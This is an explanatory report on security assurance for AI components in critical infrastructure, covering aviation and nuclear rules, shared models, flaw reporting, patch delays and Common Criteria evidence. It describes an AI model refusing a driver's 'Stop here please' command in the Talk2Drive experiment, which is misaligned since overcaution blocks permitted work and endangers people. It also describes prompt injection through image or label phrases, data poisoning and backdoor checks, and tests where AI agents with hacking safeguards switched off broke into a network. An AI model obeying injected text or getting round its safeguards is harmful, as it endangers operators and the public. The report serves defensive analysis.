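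IEC 62443 allows compensating countermeasures, which protect equipment that can't meet a requirement itself. If an old controller can't check passwords, the owner can put a device in front of it that does. If a flaw affects a remote maintenance service, the owner can block that service at the conduit the same day and install the patch at the next shutdown. Blocking the service makes an attack less likely until then, but the flaw remains, and the protection is lost if a contractor later adds another connection that bypasses the conduit.

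AI can increase the need for repairs, because a model may become less accurate when the plant changes its process or replaces a sensor. Defences that need frequent retraining or intrusive tests are hard to use in critical infrastructure, as Thapa and colleagues note, because plants have few opportunities for either.

A good fallback makes a model much easier to patch. If the chlorine model runs on its own computer and the ordinary controller can work without it, staff can patch the model without interrupting the water supply. They can disconnect it during normal working hours, install the patch, and compare its recommendations with the operator's for a few weeks before giving it control again. This doesn't work if the model is built into the controller itself, or if nobody at the plant remembers how to set the dose by hand.

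The owner also has to plan for the AI model losing support before the equipment wears out. A pump may last thirty years, but the supplier may stop supporting its model after five. CISA recommends negotiating with suppliers over which AI features the owner can switch off, and asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. An owner who settles this before buying can retire an unsupported model without replacing the pump.

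## How do aviation and nuclear regulators treat AI components?

An aircraft maker or nuclear operator must convince a regulator before relying on a model, whereas the owner of a waterworks can decide how far to trust one. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) explains that aviation authorities approve an aircraft design only after reviewing and accepting the maker's evidence. Both industries have so far mainly limited what a model can affect, because nobody can yet provide strong enough evidence about the model itself.

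### Why aircraft software rules don't fit a trained model

In aviation, integrity levels are called design assurance levels (DALs), and DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, bases its requirements on them. The right-hand column shows what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would initially accept in a 2024 concept paper.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Trained models |
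|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Not accepted |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Accepted if the model learned from labelled examples |
| D | Minor | Accepted, including models that learned from unlabelled data |
| E | None | No restriction |

Suppose an aircraft has a camera model that helps guide landings by finding the runway, like one of the worked examples in EASA's paper. DO-178C expects the maker to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. As with the factory truck's detector, tracing works for the program that runs the model but not for the weights that determine whether it finds a runway in haze, so the maker could complete the tracing without learning anything about how well the model performs.

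That leaves testing, which can't provide enough evidence at the highest levels. If a system passes *n* hours of realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* times an hour. Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of a large airliner to be no more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. The usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours. Showing that would take 300,000 hours, or about four months on 100 computers.

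This arithmetic is a good reason to stop at level C. EASA itself says it set the limit because there is little operating experience with its guidance, and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

### EASA's levels of AI and learning assurance

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the model helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the model can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. A later EASA summary (2026) adds a Level 0 for models that process information without any link to a decision.

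These levels are separate from the DALs. A Level 1 model that only advises the pilot may still be safety-critical if the pilot has no other way to get the information. As at the waterworks, the person has to be able to check the advice, and Adelard notes that they also need enough time to step in. A pilot in fog may not see the runway clearly enough or soon enough to notice that the runway marker on the display is 50 metres too far left.

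To replace the missing link between requirements and code, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the way a model learned. The maker sets requirements for the data, keeps training and test data separate, and shows that repeating the training gives a similar model. It also estimates how much worse the model will do on new data than on the data it learned from:

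error on new data = error on training data + generalisation gap.

For example, if the landing model misplaces the runway in 1% of training images and the maker can show that the error rate on new images is at most 0.5 percentage points higher, the safety assessment should assume 1.5%. EASA cautions that such figures are averages. They are therefore little help against an attacker, who can look for the images on which the model does worst.

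The maker also has to define the conditions in which the model will work. EASA asks for an operating domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the model. For example, an aircraft might land in almost any weather, while its camera model needs at least five kilometres of visibility, a paved runway and an approach angle near three degrees. The maker must collect data that covers these conditions and monitor whether the aircraft stays within them. The National Academies note that a monitoring system that uses a camera model to check for fog will also sometimes misjudge the fog.

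None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect them to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the first proposal limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow models to keep learning in service. In June, EASA (2026) published a new draft of its concept paper, which covers Level 3 and models that learn by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

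### The joint standard and the American roadmap

A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, has been working on AI since 2019. Its standard will be numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before use, in functions that the hazard analysis places at DAL C or below.

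The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The draft includes some air traffic software at a level that EASA's 2024 paper excludes, so EASA might not accept such a product even if its maker followed the published standard.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024 and intends to update it periodically. In it, the FAA acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring AI. The agency wants to use existing aviation rules where they work, begin with lower-risk uses, and develop separate methods for models that stay fixed and for models that keep learning. It also insists that the designer is responsible for a model's behaviour and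 that nobody should treat the model as a copilot.

The roadmap is a plan for finding methods, so a maker can't follow it to get a model approved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

### Where aircraft security meets AI

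Aircraft makers already have a security process, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). They identify how someone could interfere with an aircraft, reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and check that the protection works. A companion document, DO-356A, helps them do this. Each protective measure gets a security assurance level, up to level 3 for the most severe threats. EASA accepts these documents as a way to meet its aircraft security rules.

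This process covers the landing model's onboard computer and surrounding software well, but it does much less to protect the model's training. The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members build aircraft and their parts, says current guidance provides no protection against data poisoning. It adds that software on the ground has no equivalent security standard, although European rules now require aviation companies to manage the security of their own organisations.

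The process is also limited to "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. That clearly includes sending an aircraft a false update, but probably not painting a fake runway on a field, for much the same reason that the car standards leave a gap for a sticker on a stop sign.

In its concept paper, EASA covers part of this gap by asking makers to identify threats specific to AI, document their defences and verify that the defences work. It lists altered inputs, poisoned data and "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to plan a more harmful attack.

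EASA suggests STRIP as one check for poisoning. This method blends an image with several others and tests whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the image is blended with, a hidden mark in the image may be controlling it. As with the X-ray software, though, testers will find nothing unless one of their images contains the mark.

EASA concedes that no protection for AI has proved effective in all cases, and that a model's defences may become outdated faster than those of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants makers to design systems that fail safely even when attacked in an unforeseen way. This is probably the most useful security advice in the paper, because it doesn't depend on predicting the attack.

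The joint standard will help less with security at first. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association urged the committee to include security in the first issue, warning that regulators might otherwise be unable to approve AI at all. The draft presented in August 2025 left security out. The committee had approved a security subgroup in July 2025, and a separate report on security concerns is due by 31 December 2026. Until security requirements follow, a maker could meet every objective in the standard without testing its landing model against an attacker.

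The underlying American security rules are late as well. The FAA mostly sets security requirements through special conditions, which it writes for particular aircraft designs. It proposed a general rule in August 2024 and expected to publish the final version in January 2026, according to committee minutes from RTCA (2025), an American aviation standards body. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports that by June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House for approval. The delay may matter little for security, since GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that both the current and the proposed certification processes match the key practices it looked for.

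A bigger weakness may arise after delivery. At the same RTCA meeting, participants heard that security instructions from one equipment supplier don't reach airlines. Boeing said that makers had relied on many assumptions about operators that had never been validated, although work to correct this had begun. If the landing model's approval assumes that mechanics check the signature on each update, the mechanics need to be told to do so.

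### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also grade their requirements. Britain divides safety equipment into three classes by importance, and Class 1 includes the main systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency.

Britain's nuclear regulator expects an operator's evidence for a computer-based system to show that developers followed good practice at every stage, and that an independent team has checked that the finished system is fit for its purpose. In a report for the regulator, Adelard finds that AI weakens both parts of this evidence. Developers don't yet agree on good practice for AI, and any definition of it may soon be out of date. Independent checkers can show that the program running a model won't crash, but they are mostly limited to testing the trained model from the outside.

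Such testing has limits. If a shutdown system is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. Running that many tests may be feasible in a simulator. But Adelard notes that a model's answers can change abruptly between similar inputs. A model that passes two tests may therefore still fail on an input between them, and an attacker needs to find only one such input.

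A conventional shutdown system largely avoids this problem. It might compare a few temperatures and pressures with fixed limits, and engineers can examine all of its logic. A plant could still use a model to predict trouble an hour in advance. A wrong prediction wouldn't stop the shutdown system from working, as long as that system has its own sensors and doesn't take commands from the model.

Adelard describes uses such as predicting when parts need maintenance, looking for defects in inspection data, and sending robots into areas dangerous for people. Many proposals concern plant design or maintenance, where staff may be able to check a model's output before anything depends on it. Adelard mostly assumes that models stay fixed in use, because showing that every possible change would be safe is probably infeasible.

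Keeping AI out of important systems is difficult. Adelard expects ready-made products to contain more and more code written by language models, so an operator could ban trained models from Class 1 systems and still buy a controller whose software was partly written by one.

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint white paper in September 2024 on what to consider when developing AI for nuclear uses. It doesn't set requirements, and Adelard describes the policy on AI as still emerging.

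### Is it better to assure the model or limit it?

For now, limiting what a model can affect does more for security. The National Academies report that, by 2025, image models on a leading benchmark were right only about 70% of the time when an attacker could slightly alter the picture. No regulator would accept that accuracy for a shutdown system or an automatic landing. A conventional safeguard can work without identifying the altered picture, as long as the attacker can't reach the safeguard too.

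Nuclear plants can use this approach more easily than aircraft. A reactor can usually shut down if a model fails, although it still needs cooling. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its fallback, usually a pilot, must be able to take over the model's job. Aircraft makers can often assign a part a lower assurance level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA doesn't allow this within the part of a system that contains a model, so packaging a model with a conventional checker isn't enough to make it acceptable.

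Limiting models to less critical functions may also leave more flaws in them, because functions at lower levels need less evidence. Like the truck's label reader, a system with no effect on safety can still give an attacker a way in. The RTCA committee discussed an onboard payment system at level E, and one member said the main concern was controlling and monitoring access points.

Assuring the model is therefore still worthwhile, especially where ordinary security measures apply, such as controlling who can change the training data. It matters more as models get more authority, because a Level 3 system may have no person ready to take over.

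### What caution costs

The FAA says uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. The joint committee's first standard will appear after seven years of work and won't cover the most critical functions. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expects AI that assists pilots or works alongside them this decade, and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. A flight-school manager quoted by Halldale gives a slower timetable, saying EASA expects to approve nothing above Level 1 before 2035.

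Some of this delay may lead to deaths. EASA acknowledges that some AI systems improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. Suppose a model that warns pilots about blocked runways would prevent one serious accident every four years. Each year of delay would then result in an average of 0.25 more serious accidents, so waiting is justified only if early use would probably do more harm than that. In the nuclear industry, people may have to do clean-up work themselves until a suitable robot is available.

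Regulators' caution also slows fixes to AI components. Adelard expects that even a small correction to a model will usually require retraining it and repeating all the tests. An airline could wait months for a model that resists a newly discovered attack, unless it can fly with the old one switched off.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators shouldn't give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. That would rule out much of Level 2, however good the evidence for a particular model.

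## Can sector rules handle shared models and frequent updates?

Slow repairs are one of the two strongest objections to relying on sector rules. The other is that different industries increasingly build products from the same models and software libraries, but each regulator sees only its own industry's products.

Suppose one company's vision-language model reads pallet labels on a factory truck, drafts X-ray reports in a hospital and answers drivers' questions in a car. A researcher discovers that a phrase in an image can make the model ignore its instructions. The maker of the hospital software may report this to the FDA, but the FDA doesn't regulate trucks or cars, so the truck and car makers may not learn of the flaw until someone uses it to attack their products.

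### What a maker can learn about someone else's model

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) separates "upstream" assurance, which concerns the model in general, from "downstream" assurance, which concerns the model in a particular product. The company that trains the model (the provider) is best placed to do the upstream work, and the company that builds it into a product (the integrator) has to do the downstream work. The integrator doesn't control the training data or the training process, and usually has little access to the model's technical details. A truck maker that buys a general-purpose model therefore can't do much of the work AMLAS requires in its data and training stages.

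Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries suggests several checks that an integrator can still make. The table applies them to the truck's label reader.

| Question | What the truck's maker can do | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the provider released? | Check its hash or signature | Whether someone tampered with it before release |
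| What did the model learn from? | Read the provider's list of data sources | Whether anyone poisoned that data |
| Does it read labels correctly? | Test it on thousands of labels | Whether some untested phrase triggers hidden behaviour |
| Has the model changed? | Keep a fixed copy and record its version | What the provider changes in a model that runs on the provider's own servers |

The agencies also advise integrators to write security duties into their contracts and make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities. A large carmaker may be able to insist on this, but a small truck maker probably can't. The AI Act requires suppliers to help makers of high-risk systems, which would have been useful here, but that duty no longer covers machinery.

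Feakins and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why the provider's tests can't replace the integrator's. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. One model transcribes the driver's words, and a language model then picks a short program for the car to run, such as one that changes lanes. Without using a real car, the team spoke 30 commands to the system, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and repeated this with four language models.

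When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist. The other three models selected the program that stops the car. Providers train models to refuse some requests because refusing is often the safe choice in a chat window, but it can be dangerous in a moving car. The integrator can't remove this tendency from the model itself, but it can choose another model or fit a stop button that doesn't depend on the model.

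The delays were also too long for steering. With GPT-5.2, the system took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 43 metres. Its longest delay with Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel nearly 1.5 kilometres.

Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and these models are no longer the newest. The team also didn't test any attacks. But a provider that had tested its model thoroughly for general use could easily have missed both problems, because neither matters much outside a vehicle.

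### Do flaws follow the industry or the manufacturer?

Sector rules make more sense if products in the same industry tend to have the same flaws, because the regulator then knows what to look for. In *Beyond Smart Homes*, Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on connected devices. They started with 15,116 CVE entries from 2013 to 2024 and analysed the 14,696 that named both a vendor and a product.

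CVE entries don't record a product's industry, so the researchers had a language model label each product with its type and one or more of seven sectors. Two reviewers checked 200 labels of each kind and agreed that 168 of the product types and 177 of the sectors were correct.

| Sector | Most common weaknesses | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Built-in passwords, poor login checks and unencrypted data | Infusion pumps and patient monitors |
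| Cars | Memory errors | Chips, modems and infotainment systems |
| Industry | Memory errors and flaws in web pages used to manage equipment | Controllers and communication gateways |
| Smart cities | Flaws in web pages, then poor login checks | Network cameras and charging stations |

A memory error lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can sometimes use to take over the computer. Memory errors make up most of the car sector's top ten weaknesses, but none appear in healthcare's top ten. This is good evidence for some specialisation. A medical reviewer with limited time should check passwords first, while a car reviewer should ask how the maker prevents memory errors.

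The researchers also compared the mix of weaknesses in pairs of products. Their similarity score runs from 0, for no weaknesses in common, to 1, for identical mixes. For example, a pair scores 0.5 if half of each product's flaws are of a type they share and the other half are of a type only that product has.

Products of different types from the same vendor had a median score of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for products of the same type from different vendors. Unrelated products scored close to zero. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a vendor's shared code and working habits affect its products' flaws more than the type of product does. If so, a car regulator could learn something about a supplier's new modem from flaws in the supplier's home routers, which the regulator would normally never look at.

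That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers compared each group with unrelated products but didn't compare the two groups with each other, and the two differences were of similar size (0.47 and 0.40 on a scale where 1 means complete separation). A vendor's products may also look more alike than they are if one person reported most of the flaws and classified them the same way. The researchers also grouped products by vendor and by product type, not by sector, so their results don't establish whether the vendor matters more than the sector.

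Only 550 of the CVE entries, or just under 4%, affected more than one vendor. But a flaw from one vendor can still affect several industries, so the low figure doesn't mean that a sector regulator could deal with most flaws without considering other companies. The study counted 1,108 flaws in the main chips of consumer devices and 1,079 in those of cars. Because it allowed a product to belong to several sectors, many of these are probably the same flaws in the same chips. A CVE entry for a flaw in a software library may also name only the library, not the products that contain it.

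The study covers ordinary software, so it can't show how often trained models share flaws. Trained models may well share flaws more often than ordinary software does, since thousands of companies can adapt the same general-purpose model.

### Why flaw reports work badly for AI

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, who gets an agreed period to repair it before the details become public. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this procedure can't simply be extended to attacks on AI.

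The biggest difficulty is that some flaws may have no fix. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that makes an X-ray model miss collapsed lungs, and the maker can't reliably train the weakness away. Publishing the pattern when the agreed period ends would let attackers use it on every hospital that has the software, but keeping it secret would leave other makers that use the same model unaware that their products need protection.

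It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for the flaw. It might come from the maker's training images, a model the maker downloaded as a starting point, or a software library. A different company may be responsible for each of these, and each has a reason to suspect the other two. Because models are usually confidential, an outsider can't inspect them to find the cause, and may not even be able to confirm that the attack works.

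A CVE entry normally describes one flaw in particular versions of a program. But some altered input can fool almost any model that accepts input from outsiders, so reporting that a model has this weakness adds no new information. Bieringer and colleagues think reports should instead record which attacks people use in practice, so that makers know what to test first. This could produce a great many reports, since each altered image could count as a separate incident.

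The provider of a shared model can't decide how serious a flaw is for every product that uses it. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision model that confuses red and green, which is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. Somebody who knows the product has to judge that, which is a good reason to keep sector regulators involved even when the model is shared.

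They suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which providers can use to improve the next version. To protect trade secrets, a company could use a public model to reproduce the cause of an attack and share that demonstration. They also want an independent body to oversee reporting and advise the organisations affected.

Bieringer and colleagues don't report a trial of these proposals. Batching updates suits retraining, but it is too slow to stop a phrase that is already diverting trucks. The independent body seems the most valuable idea, because it could pass a report about hospital software on to truck and car makers.

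### How fast attackers are moving

The pace of attacks made slow approval a more serious problem in autumn 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use AI agents that search a network for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without tiring. The NCSC warns that these agents can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

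The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far such agents can get without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)".

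The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test also used an office network, so the result doesn't show that an AI agent could take control of a truck or an infusion pump. But the NCSC expects similar abilities in freely downloadable models during 2027, and many products will stay in use long after that.

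### How much of the delay comes from approval?

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the truck's radio software. The maker takes 14 days to write and test a patch, an assessor takes 60 days to approve it, and factories take 30 days to install it. These invented figures add up to 104 days, or 44 without the assessor's review. The table shows how long the trucks are exposed to attack, depending on how quickly attackers learn to use the flaw.

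| Response | Attack ready after 30 days | Attack ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with re-approval | 74 days exposed | 103 days exposed |
| Patch without re-approval | 14 days exposed | 43 days exposed |
| Block the radio service on day 2 and patch later | None | 1 day exposed |

Skipping approval removes 81% of the exposure when attackers are slow, but only 58% when they are fast. As attackers get faster, speeding up approval alone helps less, and it matters more whether the maker or the factory can act on the first day.

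Approval is also less of an obstacle to ordinary patches than critics sometimes suggest. The FDA says in a fact sheet that makers can always update a medical device for cybersecurity, and that it typically doesn't need to review changes made only to strengthen security. Even so, Digital Health Insights reports that makers may limit patching to avoid new validation requirements, and that long test cycles can delay repairs. Makers have to do some validation, which means showing that the device still works, whether or not a regulator reviews the result. A patch that stops an infusion pump during treatment could hurt more people than the flaw would have.

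In a survey by the security company RunSafe, 44% of healthcare organisations said they were using devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities (MedTech Dive, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many were waiting for a regulator, for the maker, or for the hospital to install an existing patch.

A maker would find it harder to argue that retraining only strengthens security, because retraining can also change the model's answers on ordinary images. The repairs that need the most testing are therefore also the most likely to need approval.

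### Old weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC also says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. In an earlier assessment, it predicted that AI would make existing methods of attack more effective up to 2027.

A good argument for checking products before sale is that flaws removed then don't need patching later. If a reviewer makes the maker of a patient monitor remove a built-in password, nobody has to patch it afterwards, however fast attackers become. Rezaei and colleagues found built-in passwords and poor login checks most often in healthcare, so reviewers can do useful work without predicting new kinds of attack.

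It is less reassuring about products already in use. Many contain old weaknesses that their makers tolerated because nobody was likely to find them. Defenders are now finding these too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many products use, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

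If the truck's computer runs Linux, someone at the maker has to work out which of those thousand fixes matter. At 15 minutes each, this takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If re-approval takes 60 days, two more months of fixes will have arrived before the assessor approves the first batch. Many of the flaws will be in parts of Linux that the truck doesn't use. Experts also had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation when the NCSC gave these figures in early November. Even so, an approval procedure designed for one or two updates a year can't handle this many fixes.

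### Generic rules for shared parts

One way to handle shared models is to regulate them once, for all industries. A general rule could require a model's provider to sign the model's files, record where its data came from, test it against known attacks and warn every customer about serious flaws. Sector rules would then cover only what depends on the product, as Bisconti and Galisai propose for standards.

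Testing a shared component once for all industries would save a lot of duplicated work. This especially suits software libraries, because a memory error in a library usually needs the same repair everywhere. It works less well for model behaviour. A generic test might reward a model for refusing unclear requests, the tendency that kept Talk2Drive from stopping. If the generic test misses a flaw, every industry that relies on it will miss the flaw too. The duty to warn customers also fails when a provider offers its model as a free download, because the provider may not know who its customers are.

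Inventories can partly solve that last problem by letting makers look for warnings themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends an "AI bill of materials", in which makers could look up affected models as they already do affected libraries in a software bill of materials.

The result is less certain if the maker has adapted the model. Further training on pallet labels changes the weights and may or may not remove the flaw, so the maker has to test for it. An inventory also goes out of date if the provider changes a model on its own servers without renaming it. Inventories can greatly speed up the search for affected products, but somebody still has to protect those products.

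### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. This works best when the maker controls the model and can describe its plans for retraining and testing. It works much less well for a general-purpose model, because the truck's maker can't predict what another company will change. The maker can avoid that problem by keeping a fixed copy of the model, but it then misses any security improvements in later versions.

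Even with advance approval, the old tests still need to be repeated after retraining. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that further training on seemingly harmless data can have unintended effects on a language model.

### Changing what surrounds the model

The fastest response is usually to change what the model can see or do rather than the model itself. If certain phrases on pallet labels can redirect the truck, its maker could block those phrases within hours. But attackers can reword them, so it is better to limit what the truck can do. For example, the truck could accept a destination only if it matches the factory's order for that pallet. If the model then misread a label, the truck would stop and signal for help instead of taking the pallet to the wrong place.

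The maker could also switch the label reader off and have staff scan barcodes until a better model is ready.

Not every function has such a simple safeguard. Feakins and colleagues found it unclear how a safety monitor would work for a language model that steers a car. A hurried change to a safeguard can also introduce new flaws, and some changes may themselves need approval.

Regulators could partly solve this by approving a fallback together with the original product. The assessor would test the truck with the label reader switched off, and the factory could switch to that mode on the day someone reports an attack, without further approval. The fallback has to be good enough to use for as long as the repair takes. A factory can probably scan barcodes for three months, but a hospital that switches off its X-ray software puts patients with collapsed lungs back in the ordinary queue until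 the new model arrives.

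## Do certified products have fewer vulnerabilities?

An assessor's review is worth the delay only if it leaves products with fewer or less harmful flaws. Studies of ordinary software and equipment have found mixed evidence of this effect. None tested AI components, so at best they show how well certification works on the computers, networks and update systems around a model.

### How a Common Criteria certificate works

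The largest body of data comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The maker writes a "security target", which states which part of the product a laboratory should evaluate and what protection that part provides. The laboratory checks those claims, and a national authority reviews its work. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

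Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At a higher level, the laboratory examines more evidence that the product's security features work as claimed, but the product doesn't necessarily have more of them. Unlike the integrity level of a truck's brakes, an EAL isn't based on the harm a failure could cause.

In *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory stresses that the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. It doesn't cover features outside the part the maker chose for evaluation, and it doesn't mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

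### Matching certificates to known flaws

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and linked them to the US National Vulnerability Database. The database adds details to CVE entries, including the vendor, name and version of each affected product in a standard format.

Their software compared the title of each certificate with these product records. It accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. It then assigned every CVE listed for the matching product to the certificate.

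To test the method, two of the researchers checked 100 certificates for which the software had found at least one match. They judged 89% of the matches correct. This figure, called precision, doesn't measure how many true matches the software missed. It probably missed a lot, because it found a match for only 684 certificates, or 13% of the total.

Of the 1,631 active certificates, 88 (about 5%) had at least one known vulnerability, as did 274 (about 7%) of the archived ones. These rates may be too low, because a certificate without a matching product record was counted as having no vulnerabilities, however insecure the product was. Of the 684 certificates with a match, 362 (53%) had at least one vulnerability. That figure is probably too high, since a product is more likely to get a record once someone has reported a flaw in it.

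About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of those products may already have contained a patch, and the public documents don't show whether they did. But one maker issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

The flaws were also ordinary, such as memory errors and poor input checks. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common in certified products.

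### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

If closer scrutiny removes flaws, products with higher EALs should have fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues tested this by comparing products' EALs with the number of vulnerabilities (CVEs) that became public while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which would be −1 if products with higher levels always had fewer CVEs and 0 if there were no overall tendency.

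| What the level measures | Correlation with number of CVEs | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |

A product's EAL is therefore almost no help in predicting how many CVEs it will have. The figure for vulnerability analysis is tiny, but it is statistically significant because there are more than 2,500 certificates.

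The relationship with severity is clearer. Janovsky and colleagues call it strong, but "modest" seems more accurate. Squaring the correlation of −0.28 gives about 0.08, so the EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. Less severe flaws would still be a benefit, because an attacker could do less harm with each one.

The evaluations may not have caused this difference. Makers may seek high levels mainly for simple products, or for ones they would have designed carefully anyway. The severity figures also leave out products with no known vulnerabilities, since these have no average severity to compare.

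A bigger limitation is that every product in the data had a certificate, so even a perfect correlation between certification level and flaws wouldn't show whether certified products are more secure than uncertified ones.

### Why the study left out smartcards

The correlations exclude smartcards, such as electronic identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, and concluded that the smartcard industry doesn't use the CVE catalogue as its main way of reporting flaws. Including smartcards would have made high assurance levels look almost free of flaws only because flaws weren't being listed in the catalogue.

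Excluding smartcards was sensible, but it removed many of the products with high EALs. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on one another, smartcards account for 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The weak correlation with EAL is therefore weak evidence about the most demanding evaluations.

Those evaluations have missed serious flaws too. In 2024 a researcher disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in a cryptographic library for Infineon security chips that can let an attacker copy a secret signing key. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI, Germany's certification authority, then certified updated versions of three products and was still analysing others. The BSI said that some affected products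 could be updated, but that customers might have to manage the risk of others in different ways.

Certificates can at least help people find products affected by a known flaw. In June 2017 an official memo warned EU countries about ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon chips. The memo named two products but not Estonia's identity card, which had the same flaw. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. Certification documents often name the certified parts inside a product. The sec-certs software linked ROCA to 16 certificates directly and used these references to find 119 more that referred to them. Finding the Estonian card still took some expert help, but a search like this could considerably speed up repairs.

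### Why counting CVEs can mislead

The number of CVEs reported for a product depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many exist. Suppose certification cuts the flaws in a firewall from 20 to 10. Governments buy the certified firewall, so researchers study it closely and find 40% of its flaws. They find only 10% of the 20 flaws in a similar uncertified firewall. The certified firewall then has four CVEs and the uncertified one has two, so certification appears to have made the firewall less secure even though it removed half the flaws.

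CVE counts can also make a product look more secure than it is. Few researchers can afford to buy an industrial controller and take it apart, so a controller may have no CVEs because nobody has examined it.

Counts also leave out flaws that a laboratory finds and the maker repairs before sale, because these usually never get a CVE. Such repairs may be certification's main benefit. Marco Ayala, an industrial security specialist, told Industrial Cyber that many vendors had learned from certification tests that their code needed repair (*OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered*). Nobody can check how often this happens without the laboratories' private records.

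### Certified industrial controllers

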